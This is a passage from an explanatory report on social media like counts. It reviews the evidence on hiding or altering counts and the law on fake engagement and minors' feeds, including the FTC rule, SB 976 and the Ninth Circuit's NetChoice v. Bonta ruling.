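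Its citations only weakly support the promised improvement in mood. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) combined 32 randomised trials covering 5,544 people in total and found a small improvement in wellbeing (g = 0.17). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had cut down would feel better than one who hadn't about 55% of the time. But the trials restricted social media use, so they don't show what happens when people use it as usual without counts.

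In *Hiding Instagram Likes*, Wallace and Buil (2021) asked American Instagram users to imagine posting a picture about climate change and getting many more or many fewer likes than they wanted. Some imagined that their followers could see the total, and others imagined that it was hidden. Negative feelings, such as shame and fear, averaged 2.99 out of 5 when the total was visible and 2.69 when it was hidden.

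Hiding the like count helped only people who imagined getting more likes than they wanted. It made no difference to those who imagined a post that did poorly, the people it should protect. It also had no clear effect on loneliness.

The exclusion of some participants may explain this strange result. The researchers excluded people who couldn't correctly recall the scenario, which reduced the sample from 436 to 280. About 96% of the people in the visible condition recalled correctly that followers could see the likes, but only 56% of those in the hidden condition recalled that followers couldn't. Careless participants may have tended to answer "visible" and "a lot more", which would have kept them in one group and removed them from the others. If they also rated every emotion highly, they could have produced the whole effect.

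The remaining citation, Lee and Kwon (2025), is about how fair users think restrictions on engagement are, not mood. Instagram's Project Daisy is better evidence on mood than any of the three citations, and it found no clear improvement.

### A warning from Twitter's retweet button

In October 2020, a few weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to encourage people to add a comment before sharing. It hoped this would make them think and would slow the spread of misinformation. According to Nieman Lab, Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales found that retweets of popular US news outlets fell by more than 15% on average.

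Outlets where misinformation was more common lost no more than the others, and possibly slightly less. A 15% cut could make a slowly spreading false post die out, along with any true post spreading at the same rate.

The change also affected the political camps differently, although nothing about the button itself favoured either side. Retweets fell by more than 20% for left-wing outlets but only 5% for right-wing ones, because conservative users changed their behaviour less. If both sides had started with 1,000 retweets each, the right would have ended up with about 54% of the total.

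Other things affected news sharing in those weeks, so the election may explain part of the fall. Even so, the result is a good reason to measure the effects on true and false posts separately, because a platform that looked only at shares of false stories might have considered the change a success.

### How the options compare

| Option | Evidence | Cost to the platform | Resistance to fake engagement |
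|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and distrust buttons | Several simulated experiments | Low, and people used them often | Low, since forged trusts may persuade |
| Approval percentage | Experiments on belief | Some posts and adverts look unpopular | Low against organised voting |
| Likes per view | Mostly arithmetic | Low where views are already counted | Low, since views are cheap |
| Delayed score | Indirect, from single-vote experiments | New posts are harder to judge | Fair against small, early orders |
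| Capped total | Indirect, from adverts and trivia | Probably low | Good above the cap, poor just below it |
| Credibility badge | A simulated experiment with reliable fact-checks | High, since someone must check claims | Fair, but accounts can save up points |
| Cross-camp agreement | In use for notes, not for likes | Moderate, since it must estimate viewpoints | Fair, since fakes must pass as opponents |
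| Number-free feed | Weak on mood | About 1% of revenue in Instagram's narrower test | Good for display, poor for ranking |

Trust buttons have the most direct evidence, but a platform would need to deal with fake accounts before relying on them. Capped totals seem best suited to an early trial because they are easy to build and reverse. A platform could show exact totals to one random group and "500+" to another, then compare how often each group clicked on adverts and reshared stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false.

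## What the law says about counts

In most countries, a platform can decide whether to show exact totals, capped totals or none. Lawmakers have intervened mainly where someone fakes a count or a platform shows one to a child.

### Fake followers under American law

In January 2019, New York and Florida announced settlements with Devumi, a company that sold fake Twitter followers. Proskauer's *In Groundbreaking Settlements, Attorneys General Find Fake Social Media Engagement Illegal* (2019) describes the settlements as the first in the United States to find that selling fake engagement is illegally deceptive. New York's attorney general reasoned that a like appears to show the "authentic favor of actual people", so a like from a bot misleads anyone who relies on the like count.

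The settlements hardly threatened the trade. The Star's *New York settles with sellers of fake online followers, likes* (2019) reports that Devumi and its sister companies took in about $15 million from roughly 250,000 sales between 2015 and 2017. The Hill's *Company that sold fake social media followers settles with NY state* puts the New York settlement at $50,000, about 0.3% of that revenue, and Devumi had already closed. No court had ruled on New York's legal position, so another seller could still contest it. Later in 2019, the FTC obtained a $2.5 million judgment against Devumi's owner, German Calas, but suspended most of it on condition that he paid $250,000.

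In 2021, the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money from companies that deceive consumers. The FTC gave this as a reason for writing a specific rule, since a company that breaks such a rule can face a civil penalty for a first offence. The rule took effect in October 2024 and deals mostly with fake reviews, but one part covers "fake indicators of social media influence". As Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains, an indicator is any metric the public uses to assess influence, including followers, likes, views and shares. It is fake if it comes from a bot or a hijacked account, or otherwise doesn't reflect what a real person did or thought.

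The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) applies only to sellers and buyers who knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake. Buyers break the rule only if they also materially misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose, while sellers need only supply indicators that somebody could use that way.

The owner of the onion-tea account would probably meet the buyer's test if she sold tea. She could hardly claim to have expected 80,000 real people for less than a cent each. If a rival bought the followers for her without her knowledge, she would not have broken the rule, because she wouldn't have bought or procured them.

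A candidate who bought followers to look like the front-runner would probably fall outside the rule too, since winning an election isn't normally a commercial purpose. The seller might still be covered, because a buyer could have used the same followers to promote a shop. The rule also doesn't require platforms to remove fake engagement, so it doesn't apply to a company that leaves forged likes in its totals for months.

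The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025. Suppose the tea seller pays $720 for her followers and expects them to bring in $5,000 from sponsors, a gain of $4,280. If a court treated the purchase as one violation and imposed the maximum, the penalty should deter her only if she thinks the chance of paying it is above about 8%. Anyone buying from an anonymous seller who takes cryptocurrency may reasonably think the chance is lower. The FTC's early enforcement also concentrated on reviews, and in December 2025 it sent ten companies warning letters about them.

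### Falsified traffic in China and paid ticks in Europe

China's rules are broader. Since March 2020, its internet regulator has banned users, content producers and platforms from faking traffic by hand or with software, and the ban has no exception for politics. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also forbid the companies that run them from using algorithms to fake likes, comments or shares. The market regulator's 2024 rules on unfair competition online treat invented numbers of clicks, follows, likes and shares as a form of false advertising.

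Broader rules would cover the candidate who falls outside the American rule, but they also give officials more discretion. The algorithm rules, for example, refer to influencing public opinion and evading official supervision. A government can use that discretion to punish fake support for its critics while ignoring fake support for itself.

The European Union's most important decision so far concerns X's paid blue tick rather than like or follower counts. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, prohibits them from designing their sites in ways that deceive users. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission found that the blue tick did this, because X called accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who ran them. The Commission accepted that X had no duty to verify anyone, but said X could not claim to have done so when it hadn't. X has challenged the decision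 in the EU's General Court.

The €120 million fine also covered faults in X's advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. Outsiders need that data to find groups of accounts that act together to create fake engagement.

The decision on X doesn't settle whether a follower count can be a deceptive design when the total is correct. If a platform knows that 60,000 of an account's 80,000 followers are bots, displaying "80,000 followers" arguably deceives readers as much as an unearned tick does. But the number is still a correct count of accounts, whereas "verified" described a check that hadn't happened.

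### California hides a genuine count

Laws against forgery are meant to protect genuine counts, but California lawmakers decided that these could also be a problem, at least for children. The state's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, usually called SB 976, became law in 2024. Among other things, it required platforms to hide the number of likes and other feedback on posts in a minor's personalised feed by default, though a parent could turn this setting off.

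NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged the law under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) blocked parts of the law but left the like-count default in place. In September 2025, a unanimous three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed about the default in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025).

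The outcome depended mostly on which test the court applied. If a law restricts speech because of its content, American courts use strict scrutiny, and the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. If the law applies regardless of content, they use intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier for the state to pass.

NetChoice wanted strict scrutiny for the whole Act. It argued that the Act singled out social media and exempted sites limited to sales or consumer reviews, so its coverage depended on what people were talking about. The court rejected both points, although it called the second a close question. NetChoice then argued that the like-count default in particular was based on content, and the court agreed.

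Under the onion-tea post, the platform could write "People liked this" or "12,000 people liked this". SB 976 would let it show a 15-year-old the post and presumably the first caption, but not the second. Whether the platform broke the law would therefore depend on the caption's content. The court called like counts "speech with a particular content", a phrase from a 2011 Supreme Court case about the sale of doctors' prescribing records.

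A law can restrict a subject without favouring a viewpoint, as a ban on mentioning the weather would. California could fairly say that it took no side, since its law would have hidden like counts whether they were high or low. But that doesn't show that the law was neutral about subject matter.

The court applied strict scrutiny itself instead of sending the case back to a lower court, as it normally would, because it thought a 2024 ruling, also called *NetChoice v. Bonta*, left only one answer. California could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters for like counts, or taught children and parents how to use them. These options would have restricted speech less, so the default probably failed the test.

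The court let the private-account default stand. That setting allows only a minor's connections to see or respond to her posts, whatever the posts say, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny. Nelson reasoned that teenagers with private accounts can't shape their habits to win the approval of a worldwide audience, and that this plausibly protects their mental health. Hiding like counts has much the same purpose. The court ruled differently on the two settings largely because the private-account default limits who can respond, while hiding like counts limits what the platform can report about the responses.

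### What happened after the ruling

The Ninth Circuit ordered the lower court to block the like-count default for every platform the Act covers and left the rest of the Act in place. The ruling was preliminary, based on which side would probably win.

A June 2026 comment in the Harvard Law Review, also called *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, criticises the court for blocking the default so broadly. The provision covered "likes or other forms of feedback", which might include anything from a view count generated by YouTube's computers to a comment written by a Reddit user. These may deserve different levels of protection, but the court assumed they would all resemble likes on Instagram. Yet the court rejected NetChoice's challenge to the rules on personalised feeds partly because NetChoice hadn't shown how they would affect many different sites. The comment warns that legislators may respond by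 writing vaguer laws, because the provision might have survived if California had written only "feedback".

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own lawsuits against the restrictions on personalised feeds. In August 2026, the judge refused to block the restrictions while the cases proceeded. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) found that the companies hadn't shown that their feeds express anything. Each company claimed to be telling users, roughly, "we think you will find this interesting". The judge replied that software was only predicting what would hold users' attention, so a feed was "a mirror" of the user's own interests. Later that month, he also refused to suspend the restrictions during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026).

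As of December 2026, California can therefore limit how platforms use a teenager's likes to choose her next post, a process she can't see, but it can't make them hide the like count beside that post. The law restricts feeds based on information about the individual user, so a platform could probably still show every teenager the same list of the day's most-liked posts, with their like counts, much like the ranked song menu in the music experiment.

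From January 2027, platforms must apply the Act to anyone they haven't reasonably determined to be an adult, not just to users they know are minors. In September 2026, the governor signed a law that bars companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

### Other rules for children

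The table shows how the main measures treat genuine like counts.

| Measure | What it means for like counts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 976 | Hidden by default in minors' personalised feeds | Blocked since the 2025 ruling |
| Meta's 2026 settlement with US states | Hidden by default for teenagers | Binds Meta only |
| New York's warning-label law | Visible, but among the features that can require a warning | State law |
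| EU guidelines on protecting minors, 2025 | Off by default | Recommendation |
| UK children's code | No general duty to hide them | Statutory code on children's data |

In its settlement, Meta agreed to a change to its own apps that California couldn't impose by statute. The Ninth Circuit's ruling didn't prevent this, because a company can agree to stop showing a number even if the government couldn't force it to. The change Meta describes is wider than the one it tested in 2019, because by default teenagers will no longer see the totals on their own posts either. This addresses one of Grosser's main objections to the test. The Alabama Attorney General's Office says an independent auditor and the states will regularly assess whether the new features work. TikTok and YouTube haven't signed the agreement, though Meta has publicly urged them to accept similar terms.

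Under a New York law, a platform can keep its like counts but may have to display a label warning users about the risks of such features. Labels don't hide information, but they can raise a different First Amendment problem because the state is forcing a company to publish a message. Another New York law, passed in 2024, restricts personalised feeds and overnight notifications for minors but does not cover like counts.

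Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, treated likes as a nudge in a 2019 draft of its code for services that children use. The draft grouped them with Snapchat "streaks", which reward friends for exchanging messages every day. Both keep children using a service, which can then collect more data about them. The final code, which companies had to follow from September 2021, was narrower. It bars nudges that lead children to give up unnecessary data or turn off privacy protections. A like count may do neither, which limits how far data protection law can regulate it.

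The European Commission's guidelines come closer to California's approach. They recommend that platforms turn off features that may encourage excessive use by minors, including like and reaction counts. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect minors. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. That case focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, not on like counts.

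The Commission scheduled its proposal for another law, the Digital Fairness Act, for the end of 2026. Its consultation covered addictive design and influencer marketing, so the law could eventually affect how platforms display counts and the people who profit from large ones. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would first have to agree on a text, and companies would probably then get time to comply.

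### Whether a counter is a design or a statement

Supporters of these laws say the laws regulate products, not speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that backed California in court, calls features that maximise engagement a "content-agnostic" choice by companies that knew the features were harmful (EPIC (2026)). The author of AB 1709, another California bill, told the California Legislature that it was about "harmful product design" rather than speech. The features listed were infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic feeds, and did not include counts.

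The argument also has some force for like counts, because platforms attach the same counter to a post whatever its content. On this view, a state that can require a safer cot should be able to require a less compulsive app, particularly when parents can restore the original setting.

The best reply is that a counter affects people through the information it conveys. Autoplay and infinite feeds keep working whatever the content is, but a teenager who feels humiliated by "3 likes" under her photograph feels that way because she understands the number and what it implies about her. A meaningless symbol in its place would not cause that harm. This makes a like count harder to treat as pure design than the features on AB 1709's list.

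New York's case against Devumi also suggests that like counts convey a message. Fake likes deceive people only because people treat like counts as information. If a count inflated by Devumi conveys a message, an accurate count displayed by Instagram presumably does too. American law can still treat the two cases differently, since the First Amendment protects most true statements but not misleading advertising.

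Opponents of the display rules also object to the government hiding true information because it dislikes how people react to it. Teenagers have free-speech rights, including a right to receive information. Mackey (2026) makes this argument about recommended posts in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, and it applies at least as naturally to a plain fact about a post, such as its like count. A 15-year-old could reasonably want to know whether 12 or 12,000 people liked a campaign video.

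California's best answer is that its default was a very mild restriction. Users could still like the video, and a parent could restore the like count. The Harvard comment points out that the "voluntary content filters" the court preferred are not very different from a setting that families can switch off.

SB 976 kept the counts hidden unless a parent turned them on, whereas the court's alternative would leave them visible until somebody turned them off. Few people use Instagram's option to hide likes, which suggests that the court's alternative would protect far fewer children. The Supreme Court has generally asked whether a less restrictive alternative would be about as effective, but the Ninth Circuit didn't examine this.

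The court's view that a like count is speech was therefore better supported than its quick conclusion that California had a better option. But the provision might have failed even after a fuller hearing, because California would have needed good evidence that hiding counts helps children, and Meta's own test had provided little.

### No display rule aimed at misinformation

All the display measures in the table are based on concerns about children's wellbeing, excessive use or privacy, and none on concerns about misinformation or polarisation. California's legislature cited depression, self-harm and poor sleep, and the states that settled with Meta were concerned about social comparison. If SB 976's default had taken effect, adults would still have seen the 12,000 likes on the onion-tea post.

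In the United States, a law hiding counts from adults to improve public debate would be harder to defend than one covering only children, because lawmakers couldn't rely on the state's special interest in protecting children. They would also have to argue that adults can't be trusted with an accurate number because it might lead them to the wrong opinion, which is close to the kind of reasoning the First Amendment exists to prevent.

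The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, including risks from their design, their recommendation systems and fake accounts. The Act doesn't specifically require them to consider like counts, but a platform could decide that its visible counts contribute to those risks. It would then have to choose between hiding the counts, capping them and removing fake likes.
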